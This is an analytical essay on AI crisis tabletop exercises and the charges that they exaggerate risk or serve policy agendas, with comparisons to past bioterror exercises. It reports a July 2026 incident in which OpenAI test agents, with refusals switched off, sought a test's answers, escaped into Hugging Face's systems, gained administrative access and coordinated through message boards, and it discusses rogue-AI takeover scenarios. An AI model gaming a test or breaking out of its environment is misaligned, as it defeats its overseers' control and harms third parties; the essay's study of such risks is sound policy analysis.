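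Both points are right, and they suggest using the formula backwards. Instead of estimating p, organisers can work out how high it would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, then ask players whether they believe it is higher. Answers will vary for the rule in the example. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent, according to a September 2026 news report by David Sanger and Dustin Volz. Marcus puts the chance of the AI 2027 ending at almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Several measures that RAND's players wanted regardless of who was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure, would qualify.

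Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, tested how well researchers support claims about catastrophic or uncontrollable AI. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 papers. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit, they reviewed the remaining 81, all peer-reviewed, and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers made loss of control depend on machines becoming conscious, which nobody knows how to test. The review shows that part of the academic literature is weak, but it leaves out blogs and technical reports, where much of the debate takes place, and its search predates the incidents of 2026.

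Bareis and colleagues also borrow a phrase from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who warned of a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". He meant that people begin by saying "if this happened, we would have to act" and soon forget the "if". Organisers of an exercise are most likely to do this in the after-action report.

### Whether fear makes bad policy

Lewis thinks exaggerated fear would be harmless if it only sold cinema tickets, but he worries that legislators will turn it into rules that stifle the economy and hurt the less well-off more than elites. Some historical cases support a similar worry. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, whose work *Democratic Alarmism* describes, counts the American intervention in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as wasteful overreactions to inflated threats. But he thinks such cases are a minority. He argues that leaders who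 exaggerate for the public's benefit usually do more good than harm, while other scholars of risk think the opposite.

A policy can also be wrong because it responds only to how bad an event would be. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney developed what became known as the 1 percent doctrine, under which the government had to act even on a remote risk if the consequences were bad enough. Sanger and Volz compare this with Hubinger's estimate and point out that 1 percent now looks like good odds. But the doctrine uses only p and L from the formula and ignores r and C, so it gives no way to tell a good response from a useless or ruinous one. Exercises can make the same mistake if players have to act but never have to consider what the action would achieve or cost.

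Marcus mostly approves of trying to shake people out of their passivity about AI, but he fears a different kind of bad policy. He thinks stories like *AI 2027* speed up the race they are supposed to slow. Investors hear that superhuman AI is close and give the companies more money, and officials in Washington and Beijing hear that the other side may win. Exercises about rival powers could also speed up the race, though the facilitators of Intelligence Rising came away more worried about the race itself.

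In September 2026, Sanger and Volz found the American government close to paralysis. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump said, "No, I don't have any." Proposals in Congress varied considerably. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes two from that summer. One would require AI developers to publish their case that a system is safe, report critical incidents and submit to audits. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to turn their AIs off quickly in emergencies, including a "loss of control scenario". Alexander cautions that it may be too soon to credit a single incident for these proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders also wrote a bill to ban superintelligence. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of a takeover could sensibly support the reporting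 rule and oppose the ban.

### Whether fear distracts from present harms

Many critics say that talk of future catastrophe takes attention away from biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that a House of Lords committee took much the same view. The committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and could distract policymakers, although it wouldn't rule out a catastrophe and noted that early-warning signs were lacking.

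Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the steps in the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, moves public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find that these causal links lack support. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if fear had attracted the money, some of it could have gone towards fixing current problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

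Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Everyone then rated various dangers and benefits of AI.

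Reading about catastrophes made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study people rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing them. Across the groups, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

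One result favoured the critics. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the risk that testing so many would produce apparent effects by luck. After the correction, a result at least this large would appear by chance about 5.1 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent limit. The drop did not recur in the third, larger study, where the estimate was slightly positive. The experiments therefore offer little support for the distraction claim, although they don't rule out a small effect.

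Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". But the experiments measured what people think after reading a few headlines, whereas critics often worry about what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister who spends an afternoon on runaway AI can't spend it on her department's welfare algorithm, however worried she is about both. Exercises may also affect people differently from headlines. Players of Intelligence Rising worried less about privacy, disinformation and bias as the game went on, though their concern may have returned by the next morning. Organisers could answer much of the complaint by including a present-day harm in the scenario.

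### Whether repeated warnings wear out

People learn to ignore alarms. Hospital staff who hear monitors beeping all day stop responding to some of them, which is dangerous when a patient is in trouble. In a comment on "Unsustainable Alarmism", Taylor Dotson's essay about climate politics, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs likes the idea that alarm is a finite resource. If it is, every exaggerated exercise uses up some of the alarm officials will need in a real emergency.

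The evidence for this is thin. *Exploring Apocalyptica*, a book of six case studies in environmental history, describes climate horror scenarios as "increasingly ineffectual". It also argues that in every case people ignored large, slow problems and paid attention to disasters they thought were about to happen. That would explain why campaigners are tempted to present dangers as nearer, as Aristotle advised rulers to do. These case studies can't show whether fewer warnings would have worked better. Nurses who hear hundreds of alarms a week are also a poor model for officials who attend one exercise a year.

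The reaction to events in 2026 suggests that warnings about AI haven't lost their effect yet. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016, lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge and disclosures by two other AI companies after the July attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, Harms predicted in April 2025 that by August 2027 AI agents would be trying to escape their data centres and practically nobody but alignment researchers would care. Still, officials may have been responding to the attack rather than to ten years of warnings, and nobody knows how they would have reacted without the warnings.

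Organisers can easily protect their credibility by keeping a dated record of the probabilities they gave players. An organiser who said a crisis had a 2 percent chance of happening within five years has not raised a false alarm if none happens in that time.

### What the 2026 incidents show

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its systems, but didn't know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said it was responsible. According to Elcomsoft, a security software company, OpenAI had been running an internal test of the model's hacking skills, with its refusals to help with cyberattacks deliberately switched off, and the agent had searched for the test's answers.

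According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that agents took between 9 and 13 July. Most of the attempts failed, but the agents gained administrative access to internal systems and read some source code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days investigating and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer, a technology newsletter. Outsiders know as much as they do partly because OpenAI chose to give the researchers access.

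Some people object that software doesn't "go rogue". They argue that OpenAI's staff removed the refusals and ran a test that the agents could break out of, so a story about a rebellious machine excuses the staff. The title of Recorded Future's article blames governance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) keeps the word "rogue" but treats the attack as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures to be expected of complex, closely connected systems. The commentary also describes agents passing notes on message boards, including one that read "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?", which sounds more like cheating in an exam than rebelling.

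The objection is right about responsibility, but software can be out of control without having a will of its own, just as a runaway train can. OpenAI didn't want its agents inside another company, and Hugging Face, not OpenAI, contained them, so the attack was at most a brief and limited loss of control.

Word choice could still steer an exercise. RAND's players wanted a way to counterattack once they learned that a rogue AI was responsible. If the briefing had called the same events an accident during testing, the players might have asked who was liable and why the test had internet access. Organisers can describe what the agents did and let players decide what to call it.

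The table sets the July attack beside RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario.

| | July 2026 attack | Robot Insurgency scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent aim | Answers to a test | Unknown |
| Reach | Another company's systems | Computer systems worldwide, and factories |
| Harm | Access to some source code and five customer datasets | 26 deaths in Los Angeles and disruption across the United States |
| Ending | Hugging Face contained it | Many players doubted that an effective response was possible |

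The attack supports the early part of a takeover story by showing that agents can get out of a test environment, work together and break into a company that isn't expecting them. Lewis's phrase "no basis in fact" no longer fits that part. The attack provides almost no evidence for the later part, in which agents keep control after people try to stop them, gather resources and pursue some lasting goal of their own. It also doesn't show how products behave with their refusals switched on, although a story about an escape from a laboratory doesn't depend on that.

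80,000 Hours writes that reality is now bearing out arguments that were once theoretical. That is fair for the argument that an AI may pursue a task by means its makers never approved. But the incidents in the article don't support the organisation's further view that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and 80,000 Hours writes that none of them has caused significant damage.

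The Institute for Security and Technology, an exercise organiser, has gone further. It concluded from its April 2025 simulation that current ways of responding to a crisis "may not be equipped" for such threats. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats the July attack as an indication of loss of control and says the institute's April and June exercises "showed" that monitoring and response lag well behind what current and near-future models can do. The attack may have made that claim more plausible, but it couldn't change what a fictional scenario had shown a year earlier.

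Small incidents may justify some preparation even without a takeover scenario. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack by escaped agents has a 50 percent chance of happening next year and would cost $1 billion. A $10 million plan that averted a tenth of the damage would save an expected $50 million. An organiser asking for such a plan could build the exercise around an incident like the one in July. If she also wants to include a takeover, she can tell players where the recorded events end and her script begins.

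## The charge that exercises promote a policy agenda

Critics who call AI crisis exercises disguised lobbying rely on three premises: the organiser favours a policy before the exercise begins, the exercise makes that policy look necessary, and nobody tells the players about the preference. The charge needs all three, but it can hold even if the exercise describes the danger accurately. An organiser with no policy in mind may run a careless exercise, but she isn't lobbying. If players leave no more supportive of her policy than when they arrived, her lobbying has failed. If she tells them at the start which policy she favours, she is arguing openly, and they can treat her as they would any other lobbyist.

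Nearly all organisers have some opinion on the subject of their exercise, so the charge depends on what happens during the exercise and what players know about the organisers. Outsiders seldom see either.

### An open advocate

The Center for AI Policy was a clear example of an exercise organiser with a policy agenda. It described itself as a nonpartisan research organisation working to reduce the catastrophic risks of AI "through policy development and advocacy". On 30 January 2025 it ran an exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, in the building where the county's emergency services work together. Guests came from public safety agencies, federal agencies and national associations of emergency workers.

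According to the Center for AI Policy's press release *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), guests at the exercise first heard presentations on how AI had improved and how much further it might go. They then discussed scenarios in which existing AI tools caused trouble for emergency services, and looked for gaps in their preparations. The harms they considered ranged from slower responses to long shutdowns. The exercise was mainly about misuse, and the published description doesn't mention runaway AI.

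Later in 2025 the centre made its best-known demand, calling on the Trump administration to require national security audits of AI with third-party oversight. The press release about the exercise doesn't mention audits. Its strongest claim comes from the centre's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, who said that the discussions "should be a wake-up call for government officials" because the threat was outpacing their preparedness. Brian Fontes, who led the National Emergency Number Association, was milder, praising the collaboration and saying he wanted people to be proactive about AI's promise as well as resilient to its risks.

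Audits of the most advanced AI systems would probably do little to help a dispatcher deal with a tool that anyone can already use. Better training or a backup phone line might help more. So the exercise, as the centre described it, gave players hardly any reason to want the centre's main policy. An official could accept everything Green-Lowe said about preparedness and still think audits are a bad idea.

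The exercise may have helped the centre less directly, by letting it say that emergency officials share its worries. Lawmakers may listen to those officials more readily than to a lobby group. The press release doesn't give the number of players, the text of the scenarios or the gaps that the players found, so a reader can't tell how many of the guests thought they had received a wake-up call. The presentations also came before the discussion, so players judged their readiness against the centre's forecasts of AI.

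The premise about secrecy looks the weakest. The centre's mission was in its name and in the last paragraph of its press release, so a guest could easily have found it. It is unknown whether anyone mentioned it on the day, but the centre was openly an advocacy group and was doing what such groups normally do.

### RAND and the case for planning

RAND doesn't campaign and calls itself nonpartisan, so it is harder to say what its agenda would be. But its researchers have opinions, and one of those opinions is part of the design of the Day After AGI exercises. Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to handle AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and conclude that the country should make contingency plans. Their source for this is a paper by Joel Predd, one of the report's four authors, subtitled "The Urgent Need for Contingency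 Plans for AGI Futures".

One question the organisers set for the exercise was which playbooks, or ready-made response plans, somebody needed to write. The players wanted a detailed response plan. They may well have been right, but the organisers already wanted contingency plans before the first session.

This agenda is modest. It takes no side on whether governments should license AI developers, pause their work or leave them alone. RAND modelled the current series on exercises from the 1990s in which senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry played through a crisis involving attacks on computer networks. Those exercises had a somewhat bolder aim, which RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes as helping to develop a "sustainable national consensus" on American strategy. An organiser who wants consensus has already decided that the problem deserves a strategy,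 though not necessarily which one.

Even a preference for planning can tilt a debate, in a direction that critics of AI safety groups would not expect. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence could complain that RAND's players always arrive after the disaster has started and spend their two hours responding to it, with only some groups going on to discuss prevention. By this reading, the exercise makes response look like the government's main job and restrictions on AI companies look like a side issue. No critic seems to have accused RAND of this, but the reasoning is the same as in the usual accusation.

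The choice of roles has a similar effect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that every scenario implicitly determines who may decide, who can override whom and who will comply without enforcement. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency all played members of the president's security cabinet, so they mostly thought of measures a president could order or negotiate. Participants playing a congressional committee, a judge and an insurance company would probably propose different measures.

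### The same advice from different crises

RAND has now run enough scenarios to compare them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs a covert influence campaign in the United States that exploits public anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, but nobody loses control of an AI. The players, who included former federal officials, law students and academics, struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond.

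RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games about mass unemployment and the growing power of AI companies. A separate RAND report also covers 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026 across five scenarios: energy in Europe, energy in Korea, Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The two sets probably overlap, because Business and Civil Society appears in both and the dates coincide. Treating the reports as separate evidence may therefore count some games twice.

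Cyber Surprise also has its own report, which a commentator who favours faster economic growth describes approvingly in the newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. In the exercise's six sessions, American officials learned that China had built an AI called LING MAO that was closing the security holes American spies relied on. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, as well as Taiwan, where a typhoon was approaching. The evidence pointed to Beijing, but the culprit could also have been an AI beyond its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

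The table sets out what came of four of these exercises. Some entries are RAND's recommendations and others are things that players wanted.

| Exercise | What the government should be able to find out | What it should have planned | Advice particular to the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Who launched an attack, and how the AI involved works | Shutdowns, public messages, foreign cooperation | A way to counterattack a rogue AI |
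| Societal Warfare | What AI developers are building, and who is behind an influence campaign | Risk management and responses to incidents | Retraining for workers, and public education about AI |
| Economic and societal impacts | What AI systems can do, without relying on the companies' word | How to deal with dominant AI companies | Trials of universal basic income and shorter working weeks |
| Cyber Surprise | How capable Chinese and American systems are | Protection of infrastructure, and coordination with allies | Sabotage of the Chinese system |

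The first two columns give nearly the same advice for every crisis, which is that the government should know more and have plans ready. The Viral Uplift report by Shenk and colleagues likewise proposes monitoring, early warning systems and playbooks.

RAND can argue that this makes the advice robust. The crises had little in common, and the players included business leaders and people from Europe and Asia as well as Washington insiders. If the same preparations help against a rogue AI, a Chinese influence campaign and a collapse in employment, a government can make them without guessing which will come first. Most are also cheap, so they can be worth making even when the danger is unlikely. Smith and colleagues said from the start that they would compare scenarios to find capabilities useful in several of them. Another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, reached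 a similar conclusion. Its report on preparing for AI (CNAS, 2025) lists situational awareness, policy agility and incident response as the key capacities.

But the advice could also recur because the exercises share a premise. RAND's description of the five-scenario report says that each game in the series presents a future "in which advances in AGI outpace governance". RAND introduces its economic report by saying that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond", which presents the assumption almost as a finding. RAND does write "could", but a reader who has seen only the second page might think that 26 groups had discovered that AI could outpace government, when the games assumed it.

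RAND's note-taking adds to the effect. Notetakers listen for missing capabilities and playbooks, and in Societal Warfare they filled in a standard template. If a player says she has no idea whether the factory robots are safe, they can record the capability she lacks, but they have no obvious place to record a remark such as "the Coast Guard could handle this". The reports also share authors, and Gregory Smith worked on at least three of them.

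Running the same format on a crisis unrelated to AI, such as a burst dam, would help distinguish between these explanations. If players still asked for better information, faster attribution and a playbook, their advice would mainly reflect how committees talk in a crisis. Another session could begin with a government that had kept pace with AI, to see whether players dropped any of these requests. Each session would take two hours and a dozen people.

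Until somebody does this, the shared advice looks largely built into the games. It may still be right, since governments do lack plans for many things, but repeating it across dozens of games adds little to the case for it.

Two RAND exercises in the same format produced nearly opposite instincts about the relationship with China, the most important one in either scenario. Once the players of Robot Insurgency learned that a rogue AI was to blame, all four groups wanted to work with China and thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before a crisis. Many players of Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage the Chinese AI, or use American access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, although they couldn't be sure that China was behind the attacks. This difference counts against the idea that RAND is promoting a particular China policy. It also means that an official who attends only one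 session may leave favouring a policy because of the scenario writer's choice of villain.

Some of RAND's analysts do argue for particular strategies under their own names. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to stop treating AGI as a race to win and to build resilience instead, without trying to slow AI down. Karl Mueller is also an author of the Societal Warfare report, which recommends community resilience and clear strategies for escalation. The strategy paper came out in April 2026, the month that series of games ended, so he could have brought the idea to the games or taken it from them. In July their colleague Brian Jackson made a similar argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, and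 treats resilience as a core part of competing with other countries.

Players could have read some of their hosts' opinions on RAND's website. RAND hasn't reported whether facilitators mention these opinions at the start of a session, though doing so would take only a sentence.

### Advocates who tested themselves

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play through the arrival of AGI. The organisers, who were also animal advocates, wanted to know whether the movement's usual strategies would still work during rapid AI progress. They adapted the AI Futures Project's game and assigned players the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders, journalists and campaigners. The game lasted three hours and had four rounds.

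The scenario began in January 2029, with parts of Africa importing an AI-run Chinese system for raising caged chickens. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The campaigners did badly. Mass protests against the Chinese system hardly affected consumers, who wanted cheap chicken. Employees of an AI company went on strike over its work for the meat industry and briefly won, but then AGI made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. Whenever war or high prices threatened, governments focused on food supplies and neglected animals. One participant said afterwards that the animal groups had been woefully underprepared.

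The charge of disguised lobbying hardly fits this exercise. The players already worked for the cause, no officials were present to persuade, and the lesson was unwelcome to professional campaigners. The organisers published their materials so that others could repeat the game, and warned that the results were a starting point for discussion, not a prediction. They also listed changes they would make, such as requiring players to spend more of their moves on animals.

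The hosts had a view that the players may not have shared. The organisation exists to get people thinking about animals and advanced AI together, and it chose its guests for their potential influence on the movement. A leader who came away thinking that AI should be at the centre of her strategy had moved towards her hosts' position. Persuasion within a movement is ordinary, but it shows that an exercise without outsiders can still promote a view.

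The Warsaw game also bears on RAND's recurring advice, because games that share a design can keep producing the same answer without anybody wanting it. Every version that the organisers ran ended with the United States and China heading towards war. They listed this convergence among the themes they had observed, and some players found it striking that two runs had ended the same way. But the organisers had adapted the game from one about an AI race between those two countries, and the race remained when they changed the subject to chickens. They had no wish to promote a war scare.

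### What AI companies rehearse in private

The AI companies' exercises invite the most suspicion, partly because so little is known about them. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe that they think could cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

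Curi's sources describe political forecasting as much as crisis management. The planners assume that Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly, but will struggle to do so. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure, members of Congress may lack the expertise, and anyone can already download many capable models, which no law can recall. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence which measures lawmakers choose after the first catastrophe.

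Curi reports that many leading researchers and executives personally believe a major incident is inevitable. OpenAI's reply that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" is compatible with this, because a company can rehearse an event without predicting it, even if some participants are sure it will happen.

Keeping an exercise private is normal. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) notes that CISA didn't reveal what incident its players had simulated at Microsoft's offices, and describes this as standard practice for tabletops. Airlines and drug companies also plan for deaths caused by their products, including what to tell politicians.

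The players in these exercises appear to be the companies' own staff, who know who employs them, so the charge of disguised lobbying doesn't fit the exercises themselves. Any lobbying to worry about would come later, when a company's representatives offer a frightened senator a bill. She will know who they work for, but not what the company learned in its exercises, such as how long it takes to shut down its models or which of its safeguards failed first. A company that wants credit for educating Congress could share those results along with its proposals.

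AI companies have made some of their policy preferences public. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the blueprint provision by provision. Other company leaders have been just as public, and they disagree. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. Altman wants an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies.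 These public differences make it seem less likely that the industry has a single secret plan for the day after a crisis.

Some critics doubt that AI companies' public positions are their real ones. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who said that tech companies have long said one thing and paid their lobbyists to do "the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy of publicly reporting serious incidents. That is welcome, but it doesn't address the audits. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that when dozens of companies signed an open letter about the dangers of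 AI, the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the industry of warning about its own technology after spending years trying to block rules for it. Neither Bores nor Public Citizen was talking about exercises.

Campaigners are preparing for the same moment. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026), an opinion piece, urges supporters to have "prepared legislation on the shelf, ready to pass the moment the political window opens". The law it proposes would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis began. Both companies and campaigners expect a disaster to get laws passed where argument has failed, and both want their own text ready when it happens. The campaigners' version is easier to judge because anyone can read it and object to it before a crisis, which is the best reason for the companies to publish theirs as well.

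### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about why people should be somewhat afraid of AI. The dispute was not about exercises, but Sacks's version of the hidden-agenda charge is the clearest about who would gain.

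Large AI companies could gain from safety laws because some compliance costs are fixed. In a hypothetical example, complying with a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large company could then have reason to support the law, and even to frighten people into passing it, because the law would remove its smaller rivals.

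Amodei replied about a week later that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard. He said that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's version of the charge, because a law that exempts small companies can't impose heavy compliance costs on them. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself. The law would still burden companies that are large enough to be covered but have less experience with safety testing more than it would burden Anthropic. Axios remarked, about the three leaders' proposals, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to comply.

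Anthropic's requests to the Trump administration in March 2025 fit either interpretation. *What AI companies want from Trump*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that Anthropic asked for the government to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly, for mandatory testing of developers like itself if evidence showed critical national security risks, and for tighter controls on chip exports. The testing would bind Anthropic, but the export controls would mostly hurt its Chinese competitors. Transformer found none of the requests on risk particularly stringent. Google, in its own submission, complained that policymakers had paid disproportionate attention to risks, and asked for a federal law to override state rules on advanced AI. Google was no less self-interested than Anthropic, since a company that plays down the danger also stands to gain if people believe it.

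AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* has a different theory of what companies gain from raising alarm. It says that other industries answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives shift attention to potential threats by claiming that their tools could one day wipe out civilisation. On this theory, companies want to avoid rules about present harms, whereas on Sacks's theory they want rules. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company on different issues. But they predict opposite behaviour, so a critic who switches between them when convenient can explain anything a company does. Records of which bills a company supported, opposed or quietly tried to weaken are better evidence than the reasons it gives for alarm.

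### What a motive does to a finding

Defenders of the exercises reply that advocacy is legitimate when it is open, and that an organiser's motive doesn't refute her findings.

The first is right, and it covers most of the Center for AI Policy's case. People with a cause regularly bring evidence to officials, who expect it from firefighters' unions and airlines as much as from AI campaigners. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, an author at the project gave a typical list of priorities: getting the ideas right first, explaining them to a wide audience second, and reaching powerful people perhaps third. He left the campaigning to others and thought that policy proposals should go to the public. One reader objected that anyone who expected disaster so soon should be lobbying much harder.

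An organiser can announce her cause at the start and still run a script in which no other policy could work. Players then know what she favours without knowing that she has arranged the evidence to support it.

The second reply is right about arguments. If an advocate points out that two agencies each think the other has authority to close a data centre, her motive is irrelevant, because anyone can read the statutes. But much of an after-action report is testimony about events that readers didn't see. When the organiser writes that players felt unprepared, readers have to take her word for it, so it matters whether she would have reported it if they had felt prepared.

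In a hypothetical case, a reader thinks there is an even chance that an agency is unprepared for an AI crisis, and an exercise organiser then reports that it is unprepared.

| Organiser | Chance of reporting "unprepared" if the agency is | Chance of reporting "unprepared" if it isn't | Reader's estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral researcher | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Committed advocate | 95% | 80% | 54% |

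The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which compares how often a report would appear if the claim were true with how often it would appear if the claim were false. The researcher's report should change a reader's belief a lot, but the advocate's should change it very little, because the advocate would probably have said the same thing either way. The advocate's report still isn't evidence that the agency is prepared, and a reader who treats it that way makes the mistake that defenders complain about.

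The same advocate can be persuasive when she reports something that doesn't help her. If she said that the agency was well prepared, the reader should think there is an 80 percent chance that it was. The Warsaw organisers' account of failed campaigns is somewhat persuasive for this reason. A RAND report in which the players decided that existing plans were good enough would be persuasive too, as would an AI company's account of an exercise in which a law it had proposed made things worse.

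Organisers who favour a policy can design an exercise to test it. The AI Futures Project invites people to test their AI policy proposals against a detailed scenario, and considers a plan weaker if it works only when a major power acts against its own incentives. An advocate for audits could tell a group of sceptics that she wants audits, start the scenario with audits already in force, and let the players look for ways round them. RAND has said it may give players ready-made playbooks to criticise so that it can improve them, but it would learn more if players could also reject them entirely.

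## Earlier exercises that faced the same charges

Long before anyone staged an AI crisis exercise, critics accused the organisers of exercises on bioterrorism, pandemics and elections of exaggerating dangers and promoting causes. Van Riper similarly accused the controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 of protecting a doctrine. Enough time has passed to compare these exercises with later events.

Johns Hopkins University has the longest record of such exercises. Pearce (2019), writing for the university in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, reported that the lesson of every fictional pandemic its experts had designed was that "we are nowhere near prepared". RAND's AI exercises were similarly consistent, with players giving similar advice in one crisis after another.

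### Dark Winter

In June 2001, Johns Hopkins researchers and three partner organisations ran a two-day exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Twelve current and former senior officials acted as the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating played himself.

The final script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) covers three meetings over two weeks in December 2002. At the first, players learn that terrorists have apparently released smallpox in Oklahoma City, and that the country has 12 million doses of vaccine. By the second, there are 2,000 cases and only 1.25 million doses left. By the third, there are 16,000 cases, 1,000 people have died and the vaccine has run out. The players also saw photographs of patients and television clips. One news summary described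 police in riot gear pushing back a mother with a toddler as she pleaded for vaccine.

The organisers let the players' decisions affect the story, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). But the sociologist Andrew Lakoff argues in *Unprepared* that no decision the players could have made would have averted disaster. Both accounts can be right, because the players could affect how quickly the vaccine ran out but couldn't prevent it from running out. At the first meeting, the briefers offered three vaccination plans, which would leave 8.9 million, 6.1 million or 1.4 million doses before counting any newly infected states.

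The exercise fails the opposite-conclusion test on that question. But the organisers have a fair defence, because the shortage was real. The United States had about 15 million doses for some 280 million people, and anyone could have checked this without running an exercise.

### The dispute over how fast smallpox spreads

The size of the fictional epidemic depended on how many people each patient infected, which the designers set at ten. The Fox News opinion piece *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated* criticized this assumption, which the designers had apparently called conservative.

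Dark Winter's designers took its transmission rate from European smallpox outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. Lakoff reports that they looked at 34 of these and modelled theirs on Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. Yugoslavia stopped that outbreak at 175 cases after vaccinating about 18 million people, but Dark Winter gave the players too little vaccine to do the same. Barrett (2006) complained in *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* that the exercise also ignored the social conditions in which the Yugoslav epidemic developed.

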